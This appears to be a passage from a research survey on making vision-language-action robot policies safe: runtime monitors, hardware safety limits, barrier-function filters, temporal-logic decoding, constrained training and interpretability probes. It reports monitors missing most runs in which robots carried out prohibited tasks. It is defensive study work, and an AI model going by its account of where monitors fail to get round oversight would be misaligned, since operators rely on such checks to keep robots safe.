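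Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, tested this by giving OpenVLA prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". The robot carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 simulated runs. A monitor of token uncertainty flagged 21% of those 95 runs, hardly more than the 19% it flagged among runs in which the robot stalled. Another detector, which checked internal features for signs that the forbidden task would succeed, flagged only 7%. This version of OpenVLA had been trained on ten instructions, none of them a prohibition, so other models may respond differently.

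Srivastava and Aqlan also changed the instruction partway through a run and checked whether the robot followed the new one. Among runs with the same pair of tasks, token uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.59. A monitor that inferred the robot's goal from internal features and compared it with the new instruction reached 0.88. A monitor that used only the camera image and the instruction's text reached 0.87, so access to the network's internals gave no detectable benefit.

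Engineers can also divide the work between monitors. Sentinel, a system in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), checks the actions for erratic behaviour and uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress on its task. The vision-language model could in principle detect the wrong cup. But Römer and colleagues object that such models raise an alarm only after an error is visible, and by then the gripper may already be holding the cup.

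## Can limits be enforced without understanding the model?

Monitors that read only a robot arm's commands may all miss a smooth reach for the wrong cup, but the arm's speed limit still applies. Many industrial arms enforce such limits in a safety controller, separate from the software that chooses the motion. The safety controller acts on the measured motion of the joints, so it stops the arm at a limit whether the command came from a VLA model, an ordinary program or a mistake in unnormalisation.

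### Safety functions in the robot's controller

Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* lists the limits an integrator can set on the company's arms. These include the position and speed of each joint, the speed and force of the tool and the elbow, and the arm's momentum and mechanical power. If the arm exceeds a limit, or the safety system detects a fault in itself, the arm stops and loses its drive power.

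These functions are also reliable. According to Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*, two independent channels check each other, so a single fault cannot disable a function. Each function is rated at fewer than 1.8 dangerous failures per ten million hours. No learned monitor in the previous section has a comparable figure.

Limits on the arm's own motion can be enforced without understanding the model. If someone loads the wrong normalisation statistics and every movement triples in size, the robot will probably fail its task, but the tool's speed limit still applies.

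The limits have tolerances, which matter when the permitted values are low. The tolerance for tool speed is 50 millimetres per second, half the limit calculated earlier for a Franka arm that might trap someone's face. The tolerance for force is 25 newtons, compared with a limit of 65 newtons for the face.

An arm also keeps moving for a moment after a stop begins. Two of the functions slow it in advance so that it can always stop within a set time and distance, but they can't prevent an overrun if the warning comes too late. For example, an external signal can switch on a virtual plane that the tool must not cross, but Universal Robots states that the tool will cross it if there is too little time or distance to stop.

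The safety controller cannot detect where people are, so an integrator has to add a laser scanner or a similar device to slow the arm as someone approaches. DGUV, the umbrella association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, notes that an integrator normally also needs safe position monitoring because load limits differ between body regions, for example to keep the robot away from heads and necks. The integrator also remains responsible for the tool and the workpiece. An arm within all its limits can still knock over a bottle or cause the harms with knives and liquids described earlier.

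### Control barrier functions

A fixed speed limit is wasteful when nothing is near the arm and may be too high when something is. A control barrier function makes the limit depend on the situation. It is a formula h(x), where x is the state of the robot and its surroundings, that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The safe set contains every state with h(x) ≥ 0. A filter then allows only commands that satisfy

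ḣ(x) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge the right-hand side is zero, so h may not fall at all, and a robot that starts in the safe set stays there.

Many commands usually satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to what the model asked for:

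minimise ‖u − u_model‖² subject to ḣ(x) ≥ −α(h(x))

This is a quadratic program, because the quantity to minimise is a square and the constraint is linear in the command u. Computers solve small ones in well under a millisecond.

Take a gripper that moves along a line towards a wall. Let h be its distance from the wall and u its speed towards it, so that ḣ = −u. With γ = 2 per second, the condition becomes u ≤ 2h. The filter sends the model's command if it satisfies this, and 2h otherwise. Suppose the model keeps commanding 0.30 metres per second:

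| Distance to wall | Fastest permitted speed | Speed sent to the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| 0.15 m | 0.30 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 0.02 m | 0.04 m/s | 0.04 m/s |

The gripper slows as it approaches and never quite touches the wall. A command to move away always passes unchanged.

In two dimensions, the filter doesn't change movement along the wall. If the model commands 0.3 metres per second forward and 0.1 sideways when the gripper is 5 centimetres from the wall, the filter reduces the forward speed to 0.1 and leaves the sideways speed at 0.1. The gripper then moves at 45 degrees to its forward axis instead of 18. The calculation doesn't test whether that direction is useful for the task.

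The proof assumes that the arm carries out the filter's commands instantly. With γ = 10, a gripper moving at 1 metre per second starts to slow 10 centimetres from the wall. If the arm can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 20 centimetres to stop, so it hits the wall.

A low command rate can also break the guarantee. At 10 centimetres from the wall, γ = 10 permits 1 metre per second. At that speed the gripper reaches the wall in 0.1 seconds, so a command that comes after 0.2 seconds is too late to stop it. A smaller γ can prevent this, but an engineer has to know both the braking limit and the command rate to choose it.

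### Encoding the distance to a person

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, wrote speed and separation monitoring in this form. Their function is

h = d_min − C

where C is the smallest permitted distance between person and robot, 0.25 metres in their tests. The distance d_min is a prediction of how close the two would come if the robot began an emergency stop now. It takes account of the robot's reaction time of 0.15 seconds, its braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, and the person's current speed and acceleration.

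Suppose the robot moves at 0.5 metres per second towards a person 0.8 metres away. It would travel 0.125 metres before stopping. If the person stands still, d_min is 0.675 metres and h is 0.425, which is comfortably safe. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, they cover 0.56 metres in the 0.35 seconds the robot takes to stop. Then d_min is 0.115 metres and h is negative, so the robot should have slowed earlier.

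The standard rule that Parma and colleagues used for comparison assumes that the person is always approaching at 1.6 metres per second. With their settings, it stops the robot whenever someone is within 0.49 metres, even someone standing still. They simulated 15,000 seconds of pick-and-place work on a UR10e arm with recorded human movements:

| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|---|
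| Standard rule, robot stays on its path | 41 | 100% |
| Barrier function, robot may leave its path freely | 994 | 62.9% |
| Barrier function, robot slows down and deviates only a little | 789 | 92.9% |

The second controller completed the most laps, but it swung the arm wide and into the operator's workspace. The third avoids this by keeping the joints close to a planned path. A VLA model provides such a path only for the current action chunk, so an engineer would need another way to limit the arm's detours.

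In tests on the real arm, h sometimes became negative when a person moved in quickly, because the arm could not reverse fast enough. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger C to allow for this. If the solver finds no permitted command, the robot brakes as hard as it can. In 0.0004% of control cycles, the solver found no answer within its two milliseconds, so the controller repeated the last command. At 500 cycles a second, that is about once every eight minutes.

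The experiments did not use a VLA model, but the calculation does not depend on where a command comes from. It runs 500 times a second, so it could slow an arm in the middle of an action chunk.

### AEGIS and the problem of finding the obstacle

A factory can equip a workcell to track people, but a robot in a kitchen has to avoid bottles and boxes that nobody measured in advance. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a filter called AEGIS that finds the obstacle from camera images. A vision-language model uses the instruction and the scene to identify the one object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton". A second network draws a box around that object. Depth cameras supply points on its surface, and software fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains them. Another ellipsoid surrounds the gripper. The function h is based on the gap between the two ellipsoids, and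 a quadratic program corrects each command in about 0.36 milliseconds.

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues created SafeLIBERO, which adds everyday obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks. Each task has one version with the obstacle near the target and one with the obstacle in the robot's path. That makes 32 scenarios with 50 episodes each, or 1,600 episodes in total. Without a filter, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes. With AEGIS it avoided them in 68.9%, and task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%. Avoiding collisions can raise task success because a toppled obstacle often blocks the target. When the researchers restricted the robot to movements without rotation, AEGIS avoided collisions in 77.9% of episodes.

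Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right obstacle and the ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. About three episodes in ten still had a collision. The vision-language model sometimes named the wrong object, or the second network put the box in the wrong place. The software also discards the farthest 20% of the points to remove stray measurements, which can cut off part of the obstacle. The theorem covers only the gripper, so the forearm or elbow can still hit something. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* and *VLPSA*, both from September 2026, extend such filters to more of the arm.

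Perception may be the harder part to fix. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* tested learned filters that had to infer obstacles from images. Collision rates on two tasks remained between 46% and 72%.

The constraint itself can also be wrong. A robot has to touch the cup it is meant to pick up, so if the vision-language model labels that cup as the obstacle, a filter that works correctly will prevent the task. Some constraints concern meaning more than geometry, and *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites a system by Brunke and colleagues that uses barrier functions to enforce these semantic constraints. Such a system still has to translate the rule into a region or a limit before the filter can use it, and the filter will strictly enforce that translation even if it is wrong.

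### When a filter moves the robot somewhere unfamiliar

On LIBERO-Long, whose tasks have several steps, AEGIS raised collision avoidance from 16.5% to 59.8% but lowered task success from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such failures to distribution shift. The filter may lift the gripper over an obstacle to a height that rarely occurs in the training data, and from there the policy can behave erratically and fail to return to its task. The policy was not trained with the filter, so its training data contained no examples of how to continue after a correction.

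The action format affects what happens after a filter changes a command. Suppose a filter raises the gripper by 5 centimetres to clear a box. If the rest of the chunk consists of step-by-step changes in position, the gripper completes the planned motion 5 centimetres too high and closes above the cup. If the chunk consists of absolute positions, the next command pulls the gripper back down towards the box, and the filter has to intervene again. A new image lets the policy correct the error only if it has learned what to do from there.

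*LIBERO-Safety* therefore filters a whole chunk at once. The software looks for the smallest change to the chunk that keeps every step far enough from the obstacle. In a test on a real robot, the filter steered the arm around a bottle while the arm continued its task.

English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, go further and correct the chunk while the model is still generating it. As described earlier, π0.5 turns random noise into a chunk in about ten steps. After each step, their software adds up the movements in the unfinished chunk to predict ten future gripper positions. It then requires

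B_j ≥ (1 − γ) B_(j−1)

where B_j is the clearance from the obstacle at position j, less a margin of one centimetre. With their setting of γ = 0.9, a clearance of 11 centimetres (B = 10) may shrink to no less than 2 centimetres (B = 1) at the next position. If the chunk breaks this rule, a solver finds the smallest correction, and the model continues from the corrected chunk. The remaining steps can then adjust the rest of the motion to fit the detour.

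The results below are for SafeLIBERO with rotation disabled:

| Method | Episodes without a collision | Task success | Success on LIBERO-Long | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 18.7% | 50.9% | 35.8% | 278 |
| AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% | 43.8% | 262 |
| Correction during generation | 82.8% | 81.6% | 76.8% | 300 |

The large gain on long tasks supports the idea that late corrections disrupt the policy. But English and colleagues took the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find them in images. This gave their newer method an advantage in the collision comparison and may also explain some of its gain in task success.

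Better perception would not prevent every collision, because 17% of episodes had one even with exact positions. The method models the gripper as an ellipsoid and each obstacle as a sphere, which can leave too little clearance around some shapes. In one scenario it avoided collisions in 46% of episodes, compared with 78% for AEGIS. It also ignores the rest of the arm and assumes that the gripper follows its commanded velocities exactly.

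### Rules about order and time

A barrier function of this kind describes where the robot may be now. Some rules depend on what has already happened, or set a deadline. A delivery robot might have to stay out of a ward until it has visited a cleaning station, or reach a charger within 60 steps. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. It combines statements about measured quantities with operators for time:

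| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G | always | G(not in the bedroom) |
| F | eventually, within a time window | F[0,60](at the charger) |
| U | until | (not in the ward) U (at the cleaning station) |

A program can check whether a recorded path satisfies a formula. It can also calculate a robustness score, which is positive if the path satisfies the formula and negative if it does not. For a rule about staying out of a zone, the score can be the path's smallest distance to the zone's edge.

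Software can already enforce rules about the text a language model writes. If an answer must be valid JSON, a common data format, the software can work out from the text so far alone which next tokens would break the format, and rule them out. A robot's token for "move ahead" may be harmless in the middle of a room but forbidden at the edge of a staircase, so the software also needs the robot's position and a dynamics model, a formula that predicts where each action will take the robot.

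Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDec*, apply this to navigation policies that choose from a short list of actions, such as driving forward or turning. At each step, the software predicts the result of every action and checks it against the formula. Hard masking sets the probability of a violating action to zero. The soft version converts each action's robustness score r into a weight and adds it to the model's raw score z for that action:

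z′ = z + β exp(αr)

The settings α and β control how strongly safety counts. In this invented example, a robot stands 0.1 metres from a forbidden zone, each forward or backward step is 0.2 metres, α is 5 and β is 0.5.

| Action | Robustness | Original probability | Hard masking | Soft reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | −0.1 | 67% | 0% | 39% |
| Turn | 0.1 | 24% | 73% | 24% |
| Back | 0.3 | 9% | 27% | 37% |

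With soft reweighting, the robot is still more likely to enter the zone than to take either of the other actions. Kapoor and colleagues accept this risk because the dynamics model may be slightly wrong, in which case the action that looks unsafe may be the right one.

They tested both versions in simulated homes with the policies SPOC, Flare and PoliFormer, running 200 episodes for each combination. They also tested a conventional filter that replaces a violating action with a safe default, such as turning on the spot. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that stayed out of the forbidden zones, then the percentage that completed the task.

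| Method | SPOC | Flare | PoliFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 72.0 / 82.5 | 75.5 / 82.0 | 77.0 / 82.5 |
| Safe default action | 100 / 72.0 | 100 / 78.5 | 100 / 75.5 |
| Hard masking | 100 / 72.5 | 100 / 81.0 | 100 / 78.5 |
| Soft reweighting | 93.0 / 76.0 | 83.0 / 82.5 | 87.5 / 83.5 |

Hard masking satisfied the rule every time but reduced task success by 1 to 10 percentage points. It did slightly better than the safe default because it lets the policy choose among the remaining actions. Soft reweighting preserved more task success, but with Flare the robot still entered a forbidden zone in 17% of runs, so reweighting isn't suitable for a limit that must always hold.

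The 100% figures depend on conditions that the simulation supplied. The researchers gave the software the coordinates of the zones, so it did not have to recognise a staircase, and it always had the robot's position. When they tested errors in the dynamics model by adding noise of about 5% to each forward step and 3% to each turn, satisfaction fell only slightly.

SafeDec would be hard to transfer to a robot arm because it works only when each token is a complete action whose effect the software can predict. A flow-matching model has no tokens to mask. In a model that uses FAST, a single token does not determine a movement, so the software would have to wait for the whole sequence.

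### Looking ahead to a deadline

SafeDec checks only the next state, so it can allow an action that makes a deadline impossible to meet. If a robot has 50 steps left to reach a charger 49 steps straight ahead, turning away breaks no rule immediately. But turning away and back uses two steps, leaving 48, which is one too few.

*Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) solves this with a second policy whose only purpose is to satisfy the formula. For each action the main model might take, software simulates taking that action and then following the second policy until the deadline. If the simulated path breaks the formula, the software removes the action. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. The result is the distribution over permitted actions that is closest to the model's original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler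 divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

If the main model finishes its task early, the second policy takes over and completes whatever the formula still requires. Yüksel and Aksaray prove that the robot will satisfy the formula if the dynamics model is exact and the second policy can satisfy the formula from the starting position. They also assume a known map of walls and large furniture.

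In one demonstration, a robot had to find an alarm clock when there was one in the bedroom and one in the bathroom. Without a constraint, it went to the bedroom. When a constraint formula ruled out the bedroom and required a stop at the charger, the robot charged first and then found the clock in the bathroom.

A larger test required the robot to visit three regions within 180 steps and avoid two others while it looked for a laptop. The unmodified policies never met these requirements. With the method, all three did so in every one of 200 runs, with each of two different second policies. The effect on the search for the laptop varied:

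| Main policy | Success without constraint | Success with constraint, by choice of second policy |
|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% or 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | 100% | 97.5% or 85.0% |
| FLaRe | 100% | 99.0% or 95.5% |

SPOC learned only by imitating demonstrations, whereas the other two also learned by trial and error through reinforcement learning. Yüksel and Aksaray suggest that the reinforcement learning makes them better at coping with places the constraint diverts them to. AEGIS had the same problem with diversions on long tasks, which suggests that how a policy was trained affects how much a filter reduces its performance.

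### Training the policy to respect limits

The alternative to correcting a policy is to train it to cause fewer violations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, use reinforcement learning with two scores, a reward for completing the task and a cost for unsafe events. In its standard form, the problem is

maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

where E is the average over many runs and d is the permitted cost. Training usually combines the two scores as reward − λ × (cost − d). The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above d and falls while it is below, so the penalty becomes as strong as it needs to be.

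In simulated household tasks, Zhang and colleagues reduced the cumulative cost of safety violations by 83.58% compared with the best previous method and raised task success by 3.85%. Their robot needs no obstacle model or separate filter when it runs, and its safer behaviour carried over to some unfamiliar conditions.

But the constraint applies to an average. If the permitted cost is 0.1 per run, a policy can meet it with 99 runs at zero cost and one at a cost of 10. The rule is also part of the training, so an operator can't add a forbidden zone without retraining the model. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that penalties on average cost often leave violations or make a policy too cautious. Its method estimates which states are still recoverable and trains the policy to recover when it nears the edge of that region. It cut safety cost by a further 57% on average over five benchmarks, but its safe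 region is also a learned estimate.

A low cost can also mislead. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a run may have a low cost because the robot took a safer path or because the run ended before the robot reached its goal. Its tests therefore report task success and the length of each run alongside the cost.

Training and filtering can work together. Kapoor and colleagues added hard masking to a SafeVLA policy, using rules about fragile and dangerous objects. The safety cost fell from 0.205 to 0.015, but task success also fell, from 86.5% to 82.0%. Soft reweighting lowered the safety cost less, to 0.060, but left task success almost unchanged at 86.0%.

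## Do the model's internal activations show what it will command?

A speed limit or a barrier function works on any command, but neither warns that the arm is heading for the wrong cup. The model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an image and an instruction, might provide that warning. Anyone who has the model's weights can record all of them, and it may be possible to read from them which object the robot is targeting or how fast it is about to move.

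The idea that a model's activations show what it will command combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the activations contain the relevant information, which a researcher can show by recovering it with a simple classifier. The second is that the model uses that information, which a researcher can test by changing the activations and checking whether the motion changes to match. The third is that the activations predict the command, which a researcher can test by making a forecast from them before the arm moves and comparing it with what the arm does. Evidence for the first claim doesn't establish the other two, since a classifier could find "ketchup" in the activations on every run while the arm picks up the milk.

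### Motions have no word labels

Most tools for reading activations come from research on language models, whose output is text. To use the logit lens, researchers apply the model's final step to an intermediate vector and see which words it makes most likely. They also collect the passages that activate part of a network most strongly and look for what they have in common. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) explains why neither method carries over cleanly to robots. A VLA model outputs motions, which have no vocabulary, and a single command means little until many later ones have followed and produced a result, such as a grasp or a spill.

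Testing a claim is also slow. A researcher can change an activation in a language model and read the next word, but a changed command in a robot policy may be noise that the next chunk corrects, so the researcher has to run the whole task many times and compare the outcomes. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) used more than 420,000 rollouts and about 10,000 hours of processor time to study six models.

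### Clamping "slow" and "fast"

A VLA model still contains the vocabulary of the language model it grew from. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used those words as labels. They looked at the feed-forward part of each layer, whose output is a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = Σ_i f_i(x) w_i

Here x is the input to the layer, each w_i is a vector fixed during training, and f_i(x) is how strongly x activates that vector. The vectors have the same format as the model's final internal state, so software can score any of them against the whole vocabulary as if it were that state. For one vector in π0-FAST, the ten highest-scoring entries include "slow", "slowest", "calm" and "calmer".

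Häon and colleagues sampled ten vectors from every layer and looked for a pattern shared by at least four of the top 30 entries. They found such patterns about as often in the robot model as in PaliGemma, the vision-language model it was built from. Action tokens appeared in every layer and were most common in the last.

To test whether the labels are related to motion, the researchers chose a group of vectors and clamped their strengths, holding them at a fixed value whatever the input. If a "slow" vector normally had a strength of 0.2 and they clamped it at 10, the layer would add 10 × w_slow to its output instead of 0.2 × w_slow.

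In simulation with OpenVLA, the gripper moved 27.73% further on average when a "fast" group was clamped than when a "slow" group was. This figure compares two altered models, so it does not show how far either departed from the unaltered model. Standardised effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, which suggests that "fast" had no advantage in at least one setting.

Häon and colleagues used π0-FAST on a real UR5 arm and clamped six vectors at a time. They had trained the model on demonstrations at various heights and speeds, without mentioning either in the instructions. Clamping "low" vectors produced the lowest paths, and clamping "slow" vectors produced the smallest movements per step. The "high" and "fast" groups made little difference. Six randomly chosen vectors also had little effect, which is good evidence that the model was responding to the meaning of the "low" and "slow" vectors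 and not just to a disturbance. Adding the same words to the instruction had a weaker effect than clamping.

Two details weaken the speed test. The robot executed only the unaltered model's commands, while software computed what the clamped versions would have commanded from the same images, so the arm never performed a task under "slow" steering. Also, half of the vectors in the "slow" group were chosen for the word "safe".

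The method was less effective at controlling which object the robot chose. Jin and colleagues tried it with π0.5 on a real robot arm facing red and yellow chips. They clamped six "red" or six "yellow" vectors and gave the instruction "Approach the chips." The results varied widely and overlapped with those for random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction had a clearer effect.

Clamping can show that a vector is able to influence a motion. To forecast a motion, an engineer would need to know whether the "slow" vectors become more active before an unaltered robot slows down, which Häon and colleagues did not test.

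### Sparse autoencoders and events in a motion

A network can spread one concept over many numbers and use one number for many concepts. To separate them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites an activation vector h as a combination of a few features from a long list:

z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line computes a strength for every feature and sets all but the strongest to zero. The second rebuilds the activation from the remaining features. Training minimises the error ‖h − ĥ‖². For OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues turned 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features, with about 64 active at a time.

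The features come without names, and there are no texts to compare, so Jin and colleagues tied them to events in the robot's motion. Their software approximates the gripper's path with straight lines, using the fewest points that keep it close to the original. It then groups similar points from different runs of a task, comparing them by camera image, robot state and elapsed time. The groups tend to correspond to moments such as a grasp or a release.

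A feature scores highly if it spikes, switches on or switches off at these events. If the gripper closes on a cup at step 40, a feature that jumps from 0 to 3 at that step gets a high score, while one that stays at 3 throughout gets zero. The method misses any event that leaves the gripper's path unchanged, such as a cup slipping in its grasp.

Jin and colleagues then set high-scoring features to zero, one at a time, and ran the tasks again. For comparison, they did the same with features that were simply very active throughout the task and with random features. The table gives the average success rate on LIBERO.

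| Part of the model | No change | Event feature removed | Very active feature removed | Random feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 language model, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, last layer | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, scoring features by how much they change at events picks out ones that matter more than features that are merely active. In π0.5's action expert, removing almost any strongly active feature makes the run fail, so these failures are weak evidence of what a particular feature means. Removing features chosen for one task also harmed an unrelated task about as much. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 percentage points on the original task and by 17.3 on the unrelated one. Many of these features are probably involved in reaching or grasping in general.

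Scaling some features changes the size of a movement. When Jin and colleagues multiplied one feature in π0.5 by 1.5, the arm lifted a bowl 7.2 centimetres higher and still succeeded in all 20 trials. Another feature added 6.1 centimetres on a different task, but they had picked it at random, not through their scoring. The list of important features also changed when they retrained the autoencoder from different random starting values, with at most two of the top five features matching.

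### A faithful copy that cannot do the task

Before trusting an autoencoder's features, a researcher can replace h with the rebuilt activations ĥ during a run and check whether the robot still completes its task. Grant and colleagues did this with OpenVLA, using autoencoders that captured 87% to 96% of the variation in the activations. The success rate fell to zero at every layer except the last.

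Jin and colleagues got almost the same result with more accurate copies. With their autoencoder's copy of layer 16, which captured 99.9% of the variation, OpenVLA completed none of its tasks. With the copy of the last layer, OpenVLA completed 34.8%, about half its normal rate.

OpenVLA's output format explains much of this. A small error can move a coordinate into a different bin, and each of the seven tokens in an action influences the ones after it. Jin and colleagues saw that failed runs typically ended with the arm almost still. Once the arm stops, the camera image stops changing, and the model keeps producing the same tiny motion.

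Models with continuous outputs do much better. OpenVLA-OFT, the later version of OpenVLA that outputs numbers directly, kept a success rate of 99.2%, and π0.5 stayed above 95% at every layer that Jin and colleagues tried. But π0.5's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3% when Grant and colleagues averaged the activations over the 50 steps of a chunk before encoding them. The autoencoder captured more than 95% of the variation, but the model failed because the average no longer distinguished approaching an object from holding it.

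Such an autoencoder reproduces 99.9% of the variation in OpenVLA's middle layers, but the reproduction cannot operate the robot. The missing 0.1% contains something that the task requires, so an explanation of those layers based on the autoencoder leaves it out.

### Replaying one task's activations in another scene

Removing a feature shows that the model needs it, but gives little idea of what it contains. Grant and colleagues replaced whole sets of activations instead. They recorded a model's activations during a successful run of task A, then put the robot in front of scene B with the instruction for task B. At every time step t they overwrote the current activations with the recorded ones:

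H_t^B ← H_t^A

In π0.5, they did this in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, for all 50 steps of the chunk. If the activations represented something like "pick up the soup", the arm might look for soup in the new scene. If they represented a path, the arm would repeat the movement from task A.

The researchers compared the direction of each resulting action with what the model had done in each task, and left out near-ties. By this measure, π0.5 reproduced the injected task's motion in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes.

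| Model | Motion matched the injected task | Completed the task in front of it |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The measure records which of two motions is closer, so a meaningless disturbance should score about 50%. Random activations of the same size scored 50% in one test of π0.5 and 45.5% in a larger one. The overall figures for GR00T N1.5 and SmolVLA are therefore close to chance, although SmolVLA's figure combines 78.6% for injections into its action expert with 25.6% for injections into its language model. X-VLA's score may also be unreliable, because 60% of its steps were near-ties.

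Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real UR10e arm with π0.5 and two tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. With the stacking activations injected, the arm went for the blocks in 26 of 26 runs, although the instruction named the toy. With the injection and instruction swapped, it went for the toy in 18 of 26 runs. It switched tasks in none of the 49 runs without an injection and in one of the 48 runs with random activations injected.

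They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 runs the arm went to the old position. It picked up the wrong block if one was there, and otherwise closed its gripper on air.

This is what Grant and colleagues mean when they call the motor program bound to coordinates. If the toy was 40 centimetres in front of the arm during the recording and is now 52 centimetres away, a plan bound to coordinates still ends at 40 centimetres, whereas a plan bound to the object would end at 52.

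A less interesting explanation for part of this result is that overwriting layers 16 and 17 nearly plays back the recorded commands. These are the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, which are numbered from 0, so very little computation follows them. On the real arm, the researchers also reused the recorded run's starting noise, which makes the playback even closer. In the simulated tasks, π0.5's commands are changes in position, so replaying them from the same starting pose leads to the same place even if nothing in the network represents absolute coordinates. The test with random activations rules out disturbance alone as the cause, but not playback.

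The experiment shows that by the last layers the model's path is set and no longer depends on where the object is. It does not show that object positions have no effect on the model as a whole, and without an injection, the same policy guided the real arm to the moved object.

Grant and colleagues argue that binding to coordinates explains why small changes in layout make these models fail. They cite LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark in which slightly moving the objects cut the success rate of OpenVLA and π0 to zero and that of π0.5 to 38% at best. The explanation is plausible, but a model could also fail those tests because it locates the moved objects incorrectly. The researchers also acknowledge that their simulations cannot separate absolute coordinates from coordinates relative to the scene. They did not try shifting the entire simulated world, which would have separated the two.

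### The robot encodes the new object and picks up the old one

In the LIBERO-Object tasks, a robot puts one of several groceries in a basket. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) kept the scene fixed and changed only the instruction, naming a different item that was visible and within reach, such as milk instead of ketchup. The study tested two VLA models and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict video. The table shows which object the robot made a committed attempt to reach.

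| Setting | Model | Newly named object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

All four models had succeeded in more than 98% of simulated runs with the original instructions. Both results are possible because, when a scene in the training data nearly always comes with the same task, a model can learn to recognise the scene and ignore the name of the object.

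Jiang and colleagues averaged the activations at the instruction's words in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, then trained a linear probe, which predicts a label from a weighted sum of its inputs. The probe identified the newly named object almost perfectly, which rules out one explanation, that the network loses the name. The accuracy is less surprising than it sounds, since the word "milk" is part of the input and the probe reads the activations at the instruction's words.

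The instruction influences behaviour. Replacing it with a random sentence reduced π0.5's success on LIBERO-Object from 98.2% to 64.9%. On LIBERO-Goal, where one scene serves ten different tasks, success fell from 98.0% to 11.7%. Grant and colleagues found a similar pattern with an empty instruction, and conclude that these models rely on language mainly when the image leaves the task open. Even when a model uses the instruction, it may respond to the topic and miss the meaning. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs. OpenVLA had behaved similarly in Srivastava and Aqlan's tests of prohibitions.

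Grant and colleagues also have evidence that information about the goal can determine which task a model chooses. They left out the instruction and edited the activations at the positions where its words would have been. In four of five models, this made the model choose the right task again, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, however, the familiar scene usually outweighed the goal.

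Jiang and colleagues looked for the point where the name loses its influence by estimating how much each kind of input contributes to the action expert through attention, the mechanism by which one part of the network draws on another. In π0.5, the instruction's share was about 26% to 28% on LIBERO, 10% on the real robot and 2% on a benchmark of two-armed tasks. They also found that π0.5's activations for the instruction varied mostly with the named object before training on the robot tasks, and mostly with the scene afterwards. Both findings fit the robot's behaviour, but neither establishes its cause, because the researchers did not alter the attention or the activations to see whether the robot would choose differently.

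### Reading the action layer by layer

Jiang and colleagues also built a counterpart of the logit lens that gives numbers instead of words. A flow-matching model normally applies its output step only after the last layer. Their action lens applies the same step to the activations at every layer:

Â = X + Δ · R(h)

X is the partly noisy action chunk at that stage, h is the activation at the chosen layer, R is the model's own output step, and Δ is the size of the update. The result, Â, is a rough draft of the chunk. π0.5 runs 18 layers in each of ten noise-removal steps, so the lens gives 180 drafts per chunk.

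The researchers replayed the same camera images and starting noise with different instructions and measured how far the drafts moved:

D = (1/d) ‖Â_new − Â_original‖²

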